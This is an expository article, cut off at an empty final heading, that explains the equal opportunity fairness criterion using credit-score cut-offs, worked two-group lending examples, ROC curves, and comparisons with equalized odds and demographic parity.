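# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning and the FICO TransRisk credit data

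## Credit scores, cut-offs and the errors a lender makes

Equal opportunity is a criterion for judging whether an automated decision treats groups of people fairly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for systems that predict people's outcomes. Roughly, it requires that people who would have a good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to. The paper's example uses American credit scores broken down by race, from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Understanding the criterion and the example requires knowing what a score is, how a lender turns it into a decision, and how to count the lender's mistakes.

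Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning that makes predictions using past cases with known outcomes. Each case pairs some features X (for a borrower, perhaps the number of late payments and the amount owed) with an outcome Y. An algorithm looks through these cases for a rule that predicts Y from X with as little error as possible, and the analyst then applies the rule to new people, whose outcomes are not yet known. In lending, Y = 1 means the borrower repays and Y = 0 means the borrower defaults. A third variable, A, records the group a person belongs to, such as race.

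### From a credit file to a score

A credit score, R, is the output of such a rule, expressed as a single number. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, defines the score in *What is a credit score?* as a prediction of credit behavior based on a person's credit reports. Credit-reporting agencies compile those reports from lenders' records of who borrowed, how much, and who paid late. People have more than one score because different models weigh the same reports differently. FICO, the brand that gave the data in this field their usual name, also has several versions of its score, according to the CFPB's *What is a FICO score?*. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk of default.

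The Federal Reserve describes how model builders produce a credit score. They take a sample of credit files at one date and check the same people 18 to 24 months later. People who kept up their payments count as "goods" and people who fell seriously behind as "bads". Builders often leave out the cases in between, such as accounts 30 or 60 days late. Bads are scarce, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them. Builders then use a statistical model, typically a logistic regression, to find which facts in the earlier file best predicted the later outcome and to assign points to each fact. The score is the sum of the points, rescaled to a convenient range. A typical model uses only eight to fifteen facts, because the candidates overlap so heavily that more would add little. The maker of the FICO score says that about 35% of the score's predictive accuracy comes from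 payment history and about 30% from how much a person owes.

The resulting score ranks people well by risk, but it rarely shows whether a particular account will go bad. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, found that about 40% of new accounts held by people scoring below 520 went bad, compared with less than 1% for people scoring 760 or more. A lender who refuses everyone below 520 therefore refuses more good accounts than bad ones.

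### The four results of a decision

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to pick a cut-off, accept everyone above it and refuse everyone else. Each lender picks its own cut-off according to how much risk it will accept, and the Federal Reserve notes that there is no universal one. Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, so an applicant with a weak score may get a more expensive loan instead of a refusal. Research on fairness mostly ignores pricing and considers only whether the lender approves the loan. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt do the same in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a web companion to the 2016 paper, but acknowledge that real banks face many more complications.

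A yes-or-no rule puts each applicant in one of four cells. A true positive is a repayer the lender accepts, and a false negative is a repayer it refuses. A false positive is a defaulter it accepts, and a true negative is a defaulter it refuses. The table below counts the applicants in each cell for two invented groups of 100, with the same cut-off for both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted (true positives) | 72 | 30 |
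| Repayers refused (false negatives) | 8 | 20 |
| Defaulters accepted (false positives) | 8 | 5 |
| Defaulters refused (true negatives) | 12 | 45 |
| Base rate: repayers among all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Share accepted | 80/100 = 80% | 35/100 = 35% |
| True positive rate: accepted among repayers | 72/80 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate: accepted among defaulters | 8/20 = 40% | 5/50 = 10% |
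| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 72/80 = 90% | 30/35 ≈ 86% |

Most confusion about these rates comes from their denominators. The true positive rate, P(accepted | Y = 1), is the number of accepted people who would repay divided by the number of all people who would repay. Dividing by the number of accepted applicants instead gives the share of accepted applicants who repay, P(Y = 1 | accepted). Both rates are 90% in group 1, but only because that group has 80 repayers and 80 accepted applicants. In group 2 they are 60% and 86% respectively.

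With the same cut-off for everyone, the lender refuses 40% of applicants in group 2 who would repay, compared with 10% of such applicants in group 1. It also approves a smaller share of the applicants in group 2 who would default. The two groups look much more alike to the lender, because the loans it makes are repaid at nearly the same rate in both.

A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The 8 and 20 refused applicants who would have repaid never get the chance. To count them, a researcher needs evidence from elsewhere, such as how the same people handled their other debts. Papers also differ on which outcome is labelled "positive". *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses Y = 1 for the bad outcome, so a false positive there is a creditworthy applicant turned away.

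### The break-even point

Where should a lender that cares only about profit put the cut-off? Let g be its gain when a borrower repays and c its loss when a borrower defaults. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is p, a loan brings in g with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. The expected profit is

p × g − (1 − p) × c.

A refusal brings in nothing, so the loan is worth making when this quantity is above zero, that is, when p × g > (1 − p) × c. Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + g) > c, and so the lender should lend when

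p > c / (c + g).

Wattenberg and colleagues use a gain of $300 on a repaid loan and a loss of $700 on a default, which puts the break-even repayment rate at 700/1,000, or 70%. This rate depends only on the ratio of the two sums. Hardt and colleagues start from a lender that breaks even at 82%, which implies that accepting a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a repayer.

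The formula is one case of a general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel work out the version in which each of the four cells has its own payoff. The lender refuses once the risk of default reaches a fraction whose numerator is the benefit of lending to a repayer plus the cost of refusing one, and whose denominator is the sum of all four benefits and costs. If refusals neither earn nor cost anything, the fraction simplifies to g/(c + g), which is the same break-even point expressed as a risk of default.

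They also list the argument's assumptions. The risk estimates must be accurate, and the gains and losses must be the same for every applicant. The lender must be indifferent to risk as such and have enough capital for every loan worth making, and one person's loan must not change the value of another's. Even if all of this holds, the best cut-off for the bank may not be the best for society.

A score of 640 is not a probability of repayment, so the lender has to look up what share of past borrowers repaid at each score and set the cut-off where that share passes c/(c + g).

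That share concerns the applicants right at the cut-off. The 90% and 86% in the table are averages over everyone accepted, including people with excellent scores, so they don't show whether the cut-off is in the right place. To judge that, the lender has to look at which applicants it would start or stop accepting if it moved the cut-off. Suppose the lender in the example had also considered a stricter cut-off and a looser one.

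| Cut-off | Group 1: repayers and defaulters accepted | Group 2: repayers and defaulters accepted | Profit at $300 and $700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 56 and 4 | 14 and 1 | $17,500 |
| Original | 72 and 8 | 30 and 5 | $21,500 |
| Loose | 78 and 12 | 42 and 13 | $18,500 |

Loosening the strict cut-off to the original one adds 16 repayers and 4 defaulters in each group. These extra borrowers repay 80% of the time, above the 70% break-even point, so profit rises by $4,000. Loosening it further to the loose cut-off adds 6 repayers and 4 defaulters from group 1, and 12 repayers and 8 defaulters from group 2. These borrowers repay only 60% of the time, so profit falls by $3,000. The original cut-off is therefore the most profitable of the three.

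A lender that wanted to be right as often as possible would prefer the loose cut-off to the original. The loose cut-off gets 165 of the 200 decisions right (120 repayers accepted and 45 defaulters refused), against 159 for the original. Counting correct decisions amounts to setting c equal to g, which lowers the break-even point to 50% and makes the last applicants added by the loose cut-off worth accepting.

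### The ROC curve

Each cut-off gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates from zero, when the cut-off is above every score and the lender accepts nobody, to 100%, when it is below every score and the lender accepts everybody.

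In group 1, the false positive and true positive rates at the three cut-offs are 20% and 70%, then 40% and 90%, then 60% and 97.5%. In group 2, they are 2% and 28%, then 10% and 60%, then 26% and 84%. Both curves climb steeply and then flatten out because nearly all of the first people accepted repay, while a growing share of those accepted later do not.

An uninformative score would produce a straight diagonal from corner to corner, because loosening the cut-off would let in repayers and defaulters at equal rates. A perfect score's curve would run straight up the left edge to the top corner, because every repayer would be accepted before the first defaulter. The area under the curve summarizes how close a score comes to this. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the area as the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen repayer and a randomly chosen defaulter. Joining the points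 in the example with straight lines gives areas of about 0.81 for group 1 and 0.83 for group 2.

The 30-point gap in true positive rates at the original cut-off arises because a larger share of group 2's repayers score below it. The gap can hardly come from worse prediction in group 2, since this score separates repayers from defaulters about equally well in both groups. The base rate doesn't affect the ROC curve, which treats repayers and defaulters separately. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about real scores, noting that a lower curve for one group means the score predicts less accurately for that group and doesn't show how often the group defaults.

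The most profitable point on the curve depends on the group's base rate. Among 100 applicants from group 1, raising the true positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.8 repayers, worth $240, and raising the false positive rate by one point adds 0.2 defaulters, who cost $140. Loosening the cut-off therefore pays as long as the true positive rate rises by at least 0.58 points for each point of false positive rate. In group 2 the corresponding sums are $150 and $350, so the true positive rate has to rise by at least 2.3 points. The lender therefore stops on a much steeper part of the curve in group 2, although it holds both groups to the same 70% chance of repayment.

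Credit scores became a test case for fairness partly because they affect so many credit decisions. Fair Isaac estimated, according to the Federal Reserve report, that FICO scores were used in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year and over three-quarters of new mortgages. But credit files normally do not record race, so outsiders could rarely check how scores and cut-offs affected different racial groups.

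## Equal opportunity defined and told apart from its rivals

In the two-group example, a single cut-off gave loans to 90% of the repayers in group 1 and to 60% of those in group 2. Equal opportunity requires these two percentages to be the same. Hardt and colleagues define it for a binary predictor Ŷ, which is 1 when the lender accepts and 0 when it refuses. With two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, the predictor satisfies equal opportunity with respect to A and Y if

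P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side is a group's true positive rate. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, requires Ŷ and A to be independent conditional on Y. Among people who will repay, the chance of acceptance must be the same in every group, and likewise among people who won't. When outcomes and decisions are both yes-or-no, this amounts to the equation above plus the same equation with Y = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal.

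Equal opportunity drops the second equation because it applies only to people with what Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome. Their examples are not defaulting on a loan, being admitted to a college and receiving a promotion. When a lender turns away someone who would have repaid, that person loses a loan that would have benefited both sides, whereas the lender has good reason to turn away someone who would default. Equal opportunity therefore lets the lender accept defaulters at different rates in different groups. Any rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, but not the other way round. Because the weaker criterion allows more rules, the most profitable rule under it is at least as profitable as the most profitable rule under equalized odds.

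Demographic parity, the older and simpler criterion, does not use the outcome. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), meaning the lender accepts the same share of each group. American employment guidelines from 1978 contain a looser version. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes it as a rule of thumb under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another.

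### Lowering the cut-off for group 2

Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off for group 1 and lowers the one for group 2 until it accepts 45 of that group's 50 repayers. It then also accepts 15 of the 50 defaulters.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, original cut-off | Group 2, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted | 72 of 80 | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Defaulters accepted | 8 of 20 | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
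| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Share accepted | 80% | 35% | 60% |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 90% | 86% | 75% |
| Profit at $300 and $700 | $16,000 | $5,500 | $3,000 |

The decisions now satisfy equal opportunity. They do not satisfy equalized odds, because defaulters still have a 40% chance of a loan in group 1 and a 30% chance in group 2. They do not satisfy demographic parity either, since the lender accepts 80% of one group and 60% of the other, which falls just short even of the four-fifths ratio. The lender also no longer ignores group membership, because it needs to know an applicant's group to choose the cut-off.

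The change costs the lender $2,500, because only 15 of the 25 people it adds repay. That is 60%, and the lender needs 70% to break even. Demographic parity at group 1's acceptance rate would cost more. The lender would have to accept 80 people from group 2, and at most 50 of them would repay, so at least 30 would default. To satisfy equalized odds at a true positive rate of 90%, the lender would have to deliberately make worse decisions about group 2. It cannot use the score to bring group 1's false positive rate below 40% at that level, so it could match the groups only by accepting five more of group 2's defaulters and none of its remaining repayers.

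### Decisions and scores

The new cut-off corrects the decision but doesn't change the score. Equalized odds can also apply to the score itself, which requires R to be independent of A given Y. Repayers then have the same distribution of scores in every group, and so do defaulters. Any rule that uses only such a score, including a common cut-off, satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity only for yes-or-no decisions, but its natural counterpart for a score is that repayers have the same distribution of scores in every group.

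The score in the example fails that condition. The gap between the groups' true positive rates shrinks from 42 points at the strict cut-off to 13.5 points at the loose one. A lenient lender would therefore look much fairer than a strict one using the same score, and a test of one lender's decisions is weak evidence about a lender with a different cut-off.

Demographic parity can also be applied to scores, where it requires R to be independent of A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that using any one cut-off for all groups preserves this independence, but using separate cut-offs may break it. Calibration within groups is another condition on scores, and it generally conflicts with equalized odds.

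### Ignoring the protected attribute

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the common idea that a lender is fair if it doesn't know the applicant's race, because other features usually contain "redundant encodings" of such an attribute, from which a model can work it out. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting Pinterest, which was once slightly more common among women in the United States. One such clue reveals almost nothing about a person, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and together they predict gender well. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a learning algorithm that no longer has the attribute will reconstruct it from these clues and arrive at much the same rule as before.

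This argument is harder to apply to a traditional credit score, because a model with eight to fifteen facts from a credit file has far fewer clues to the attribute. Barocas and colleagues accept that small, carefully chosen sets of features may not encode the attribute well. They still think removing it can do harm, for instance in medicine, where the right drug sometimes depends on race through underlying causes. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give an example in which ignoring the group causes the error. In one group's culture, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the other group does the reverse. A recruiter who looks for economics graduates in both groups will pick the less talented students from the first. The lender in the two-group example also refused 40% of group 2's repayers using only one score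 and one cut-off, without any hidden encoding of the group.

The case for unawareness is stronger when a feature bears directly on repayment. Hardt and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, people's financial activity is related to their group only through whether they repay, and the most accurate score combines this activity with an adjustment for group, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends on income alone, incomes differ between groups, and the most accurate score is income. The adjusted score looks like profiling, while the income score doesn't seem directly discriminatory. Yet both fail equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no test based only on those three variables can tell the worlds apart. They call such tests "oblivious", a category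 that includes equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. They conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate further and does not prove unfairness.

*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) notes that it is illegal in the United States to use race as an input to consumer lending models. A separate cut-off for each race is hard to reconcile with that rule. To measure true positive rates by race, lenders usually have to guess race from surname and address, and even a guess tuned for accuracy can substantially bias the measured rates.

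### Two objections to demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues first object, following Dwork and colleagues, that demographic parity does not ensure fairness. A lender could choose carefully in group 1 and carelessly in group 2, and still pass the test if it accepted the same percentage of each. If it accepted 80 people from group 2 by lottery, for example, it would lend to about 40 repayers and 40 defaulters. Dwork and colleagues worry that a firm might deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build a case against the whole group. Barocas and colleagues add that a firm can also give a group a poor track record without malice, because it may have less data on that group and choose badly there.

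Equal opportunity only partly prevents this. It stops the lender from filling its quota with defaulters in place of repayers, as demographic parity allows, but the lender can still add as many defaulters as it likes. For example, a lottery that accepted 90% of group 2 would take in about 45 repayers and 45 defaulters, and its true positive rate would be 90%, as the criterion requires. Equalized odds would rule out this lottery because it accepts 90% of group 2's defaulters, while the lender accepts only 40% of group 1's. Dwork and colleagues also object that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups, and the same applies to true positive rates. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, reexamines the arguments in both papers and finds the case against demographic parity "rather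 weak".

The second objection is that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that could foresee every outcome would accept only the 80 repayers in group 1 and the 50 in group 2. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to turn away 30 people it knew would repay, lend to 30 it knew would default, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues say the perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it represents what actually happens. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow it, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. The second objection seems to me the stronger of the two, but it depends on the outcome being something a fair lender ought to predict.

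### When the recorded outcome is itself unjust

Hertweck and colleagues discuss a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which records show women repaying less often than men. One explanation is that lenders were more lenient with men who paid late, so equally reliable men and women ended up with different credit histories. Another is that women are more often single parents and actually find it harder to repay.

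If the first explanation is right, demographic parity is easy to defend, because a perfect predictor of Y would only reproduce the lenders' favouritism. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, separate the recorded outcome from the "construct", the quality the decision-maker cares about. They propose that only an equally large gap in the construct can justify a gap in acceptance rates. If the groups are in fact equally reliable, there is no such gap, and acceptance rates should be equal. If the records are accurate, the same principle leads to equalized odds. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and they offer a mixed version with a parameter for how biased the data are.

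The second explanation leads to a more ambitious defence of demographic parity. The records are right, but the circumstances behind them may be unjust, and a lender that predicts accurately passes the injustice on. Dwork and colleagues criticise demographic parity but give a similar reason for affirmative action: the usual measures may miss potential that went undeveloped because of unequal access to resources. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls demographic parity "non-conservative" because it often forces a change in the status quo. Equal opportunity, by contrast, takes the recorded outcomes as they are. But Hertweck and colleagues use counterexamples to argue that demographic parity can be the wrong remedy even when groups start with equal potential and grow apart through injustice, and that it can be the right remedy in other cases.

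Bias in the data can even be a reason to use equal opportunity. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study two groups with the same true base rate, where the data wrongly mark some of the disadvantaged group's repayers as defaulters or leave some of them out. They prove that, among rules satisfying equal opportunity, the one most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate rule on the true data. The result requires that the disadvantaged group not be too large and the outcomes not too noisy. For instance, it holds if the group makes up at most a third of the population and the best possible rule errs less than a quarter of the time.

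For example, suppose group 2 is identical to group 1, with 80 repayers, 72 of them above the cut-off, but the records mislabel 30 of the repayers at random as defaulters. About 45 of the 50 remaining repayers are above the cut-off, which is still 90%, so the correct rule still passes equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds because the recorded false positive rate in group 2 rises from 40% to 70%. If the 30 repayers are missing from the data instead, the correct rule accepts 53 of the 70 people left, or 76%, and fails demographic parity against group 1's 80%. Blum and Stangl's worked counterexample to demographic parity also uses missing data.

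All of this depends on the errors being random. Suppose that, in the table above, 30 of the 35 refused "defaulters" in group 2 would have repaid. The recorded true positive rate is 90%, but the real one is 45 out of 80, or 56%. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) reaches a similar result for data shaped by past prejudice. In one of its examples, every rule adjusted to a common true positive rate between 58% and 95% on the training data still put the disadvantaged group at a disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased and call for scrutiny by domain experts. Barocas and colleagues go further and suggest that, where nobody can agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right to suspend the use of supervised learning.

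### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues also defend their criteria by the incentives they create. The argument has four premises:

1. A score often predicts badly for some groups, for instance because a group is small and the lender has little data on it.
2. A lender that simply maximizes profit turns away people it cannot identify as good risks, so the cost of poor prediction falls on that group's repayers, who have no way to improve the score.
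3. Under equal opportunity the lender must accept those repayers at the same rate as everyone else's. With a poor score it can only do so by accepting more defaulters too, and it bears the losses.
4. The lender, unlike the applicants, can reduce those losses by collecting better data and building a better model.

Equal opportunity therefore gives the lender a stronger reason to improve its predictions for people it used to predict badly. Suppose that with better data on group 2, the lender's most profitable cut-off would accept 45 repayers and 5 defaulters, for a profit of $10,000. A lender with no fairness constraint was making $5,500 from the group, so it would gain $4,500. Under equal opportunity, the lender was making $3,000, so it would gain $7,000.

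The argument holds even though group 2's score in the example is no worse than group 1's. The gap at a common cut-off comes from uncertainty combined with different base rates, and a score that predicted perfectly would remove it. This is why Hardt and colleagues speak of transferring the "burden of uncertainty" to the decision-maker.

However, this incentive shrinks with the size of the group, so it is weak where it is most needed. If group 2 had 10 applicants instead of 100, the gain would be $700, which might not pay for the new data. Equalized odds gives the lender a stronger incentive because its decisions about everyone can be no more accurate than its decisions about the worst-predicted group, however small that group is.

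Even when the losses are large, investing in prediction is only one possible response. The lender could also accept fewer repayers from the better-served group, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down. The paper observes that equalizing true positive rates at the smallest loss usually means raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. In the current example, the lender earns the most by raising group 2's rate to 90%. But if group 2 had 200 applicants in the same proportions, equalizing at 90% would earn $22,000, while equalizing at 70% would earn about $23,300, assuming the ROC curve is a straight line between the known cut-offs. At 70%, the lender would return to its strict cut-off for group 1, turning away 16 repayers it used to accept, and group 2's rate would rise only from 60% to 70%.

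Equalized odds also gives the lender an incentive to predict the better-predicted group less accurately. The lender gains nothing from accuracy beyond what it can achieve for the worst-predicted group, so it could save money by no longer buying the data that provide the extra accuracy.

A lender can also stop serving a group. At the lower cut-off, the lender earns $13,500 from repayers in group 2 and loses $700 on each of 15 defaulters. If a default cost more than $900, the lender would lose money on the group and might prefer not to serve it. It could do this without openly refusing anyone. Dwork and colleagues describe a vendor that drives a group away by showing its members a hostile advertisement. People who never apply are not counted in a true positive rate calculated from applications.

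*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) shows that a market can be unfair even when each firm's classifier satisfies a criterion such as equal opportunity. The degree of unfairness depends on how correlated the classifiers are and how much their data overlap. There is little direct evidence on whether lenders would invest as the argument predicts. *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Error Inequality in Data-driven Markets* finds, in a simple economic model, that an unregulated monopoly invests unequally in data on different groups, which fits the second premise. But the model is about services such as web search, where customers also want accurate predictions, whereas borrowers who are going to default don't want the lender to predict it. The 2019 poster on the same work expressly excludes loans.

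## Computing the cut-offs that satisfy the criterion

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity without building a new score. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust only how the lender turns its output into a decision, an approach called post-processing. The alternatives are pre-processing, which alters the training data, and in-processing, which alters the training itself. The lender needs to know how scores, groups and outcomes were jointly distributed among past borrowers to choose the adjustment, but needs only a new applicant's score and group to apply it.

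Hardt and colleagues call the adjusted rule a derived predictor. A predictor Ỹ is derived from R and A if it is a possibly randomized function of R and A alone. Two applicants from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of a loan, whatever else is in their credit files. Because the function may be randomized, the lender can settle some cases by lottery, as a few of the solutions below require.

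### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender has only the old rule's decisions, perhaps because it buys them from a vendor that keeps the score secret. The new rule then has two settings for each group a. Let u be the chance of accepting someone the old rule accepted, and v the chance of accepting someone it refused. If the old rule had a true positive rate of τ and a false positive rate of φ in the group, the new rates are

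TPR = u τ + v (1 − τ) and FPR = u φ + v (1 − φ).

On the ROC plot, setting u and v both to 0 gives the point (0, 0), and setting both to 1 gives (1, 1). Keeping every old decision (u = 1, v = 0) gives the old point (φ, τ), and reversing every one (u = 0, v = 1) gives (1 − φ, 1 − τ). Values of u and v from 0 to 1 give exactly the points in the four-sided region with these corners, called their convex hull. In the two-group example with the original cut-off, both regions have corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Group 1's other corners are (40%, 90%) and (60%, 10%), and group 2's are (10%, 60%) and (90%, 40%).

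The lender now looks for the best pair of points, one in each region. Let q_a be group a's share of all applicants and π_a its base rate. Counting a loss of c for each accepted defaulter and g for each refused repayer, the lender minimizes

Σ_a q_a [(1 − π_a) c FPR_a + π_a g (1 − TPR_a)],

subject to TPR_1 = TPR_2 and to every u and v lying between 0 and 1. For equalized odds it adds the constraint FPR_1 = FPR_2. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the four settings, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

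In the example, the solution is unattractive. The lender keeps its decisions for group 2 and rejects a random third of the people it used to accept in group 1, so that both groups have a true positive rate of 60%. Expected profit falls from $21,500 to about $16,200. Raising group 2 to 90% instead would reduce profit further. Without the score to identify the better risks, the lender would have to accept a random three-quarters of the 65 people the old rule refused, or about 49, and about 34 of them would default.

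### Starting from a score

By setting a cut-off on the score for each group, the lender can choose any point on that group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires the chosen points to have the same true positive rate, but their false positive rates can differ. If the curves are continuous, each one includes every true positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the lender can pick any rate and find one fixed cut-off for each group that achieves it, without randomizing between cut-offs.

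Continuity fails when many people share a score or when a group is very small. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sample with two people in one group and three in the other. A fixed rule can accept none, half or all of the first group and none, one third, two thirds or all of the second, so the rates match only if it accepts everybody or nobody. A lottery among people with the same score makes the rates in between possible. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example, using demographic parity, in which randomizing reduces the error rate of the best fair rule from 1/2 to 3/8.

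Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because all groups must have the same true and false positive rates, and their curves may not cross at a useful point. The lender can use two cut-offs for a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and accepting people in between with a fixed probability. This puts the group on the straight line between the two points on its curve. The lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by varying the cut-offs and the probability. All groups can reach the points that lie on or under every group's curve, and the best of these are on whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. The group with the lowest curve at the chosen point uses a single cut-off, and the others need random acceptance between two cut-offs to match it.

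In the example, group 1 has the lower curve until the false positive rate reaches about 46%, assuming straight lines between the known cut-offs. The most profitable common point is a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%, which group 1 reaches at its strict cut-off. For group 2, the lender accepts the 14 repayers and 1 defaulter above the strict cut-off. Another 28 repayers and 12 defaulters score between the strict and loose cut-offs, and the lender accepts each with a probability of 75%. On average it lends to 35 of the 50 repayers and 10 of the 50 defaulters, so the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 20%.

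| Rule | Group 1: TPR and FPR | Group 2: TPR and FPR | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off, no constraint | 90% and 40% | 60% and 10% | $21,500 |
| Equal opportunity, from the score | 90% and 40% | 90% and 30% | $19,000 |
| Equalized odds, from the score | 70% and 20% | 70% and 20% | $17,500 |
| Equal opportunity, from old decisions only | 60% and 27% | 60% and 10% | $16,200 |
| Equalized odds, from old decisions only | 69% and 31% | 69% and 31% | $11,900 |

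### Searching for the best common rate

Once the lender has chosen a common true positive rate t, equal opportunity fixes every group's cut-off, so the problem has one unknown however many groups there are. If a higher score always means a higher chance of repayment, total profit is a concave function of t, rising to a single peak and then falling. Hardt and colleagues find the peak by ternary search. The lender compares the profit at one-third and two-thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the less profitable point, and repeats. After 20 rounds, the remaining range is about 0.03 percentage points wide.

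In the example, a common rate of 60% yields a profit of $17,500, 70% about $18,700, 80% about $18,800 and 90% $19,000. At 95%, profit falls to about $6,800, because lending to the last 5 repayers in group 2 also means lending to 35 defaulters. Profit hardly changes between 70% and 90%, although the choice matters a great deal to the applicants. A small change in costs or group sizes could move the most profitable rate from one end of this range to the other.

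The search needs each group's ROC curve, size and base rate but no individual records, so researchers can run it on published tables. The *Demo* notebook from Responsibly, a Python library for fairness, does this with the Federal Reserve's credit-score figures.

### The condition at the optimum

What do the best cut-offs have in common? Suppose the lender raises the common rate t by a tiny amount dt. In group a, this adds q_a π_a dt repayers for every applicant in the population. The people it adds are right at the group's cut-off, where the chance of repayment is p_a, so each new repayer comes with (1 − p_a)/p_a new defaulters on average. Profit therefore changes by dt times

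Σ_a q_a π_a [g − c (1 − p_a)/p_a].

At the best t, neither a small rise nor a small fall can increase profit, so this sum is zero.

The bracket is the net gain from one more repayer in group a, after subtracting the losses from the defaulters admitted along with them. It is positive when p_a is above the break-even point c/(c + g) and negative when p_a is below it. A weighted sum of such terms can be zero only if all of them are zero or if some are positive and others negative. So unless every group's marginal applicant is exactly at break-even, the lender goes below break-even in at least one group, making some loans it expects to lose money on, and stays above it in at least one other, refusing some loans it expects to profit from.

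In this example, two new groups have 100 applicants each, and each person's score equals their true chance of repayment. In group L, chances range evenly from 0 to 1, so half the group repays. In group H, higher chances are more common (the density at p is 2p), and two-thirds repay. With a cut-off at s, the true positive rate is 1 − s² in group L and 1 − s³ in group H. The lender again gains $300 if a borrower repays and loses $700 if they default, so a cut-off of 70% for both groups would maximize its profit.

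| | Cut-off in H | Cut-off in L | TPR in H | TPR in L | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 70.0% | 66% | 51% | $12,600 |
| Bring H down to L's rate | 78.8% | 70.0% | 51% | 51% | $12,010 |
| Bring L up to H's rate | 70.0% | 58.6% | 66% | 66% | $11,950 |
| Best common rate | 74.7% | 64.6% | 58% | 58% | $12,290 |

At the best common rate, approving one more repayer from group H brings in about $63 net, and approving one more from group L costs about $84. Group H has four repayers for every three in group L, and 4 × $63 equals 3 × $84, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Equal opportunity costs this lender about 2.5% of its profit. Repayers in group H now have a smaller chance of a loan than before.

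*Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) derives an explicit formula for the cut-offs when there are two groups and both kinds of mistake count equally. The lender accepts an applicant from the first group if the chance of repayment is at least 1/(2 − θ/(q_1 π_1)), and from the second if it is at least 1/(2 + θ/(q_2 π_2)). θ is the same for both groups and is set to make their true positive rates equal. Substituting these cut-offs into the sum above, with g = c, gives zero. Because θ is divided by the number of repayers in each group, the cut-off moves further from 1/2 in the group with fewer repayers. If one group is a small minority, the lender makes nearly all of the adjustment to that group's cut-off and leaves the majority's close to 1/2.

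A lender can also allow a small gap in true positive rates. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) gives the best rules for any permitted gap, leaving the ordinary rule unchanged if it is already within the limit. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the same formula as Chzhen and colleagues but search over the multiplier instead of the common rate. A multiplier of zero gives the ordinary cut-off of 1/2, and increasing its size narrows the gap, so they can repeatedly halve the search range until the gap is as small as they want.

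### What an accurate score guarantees

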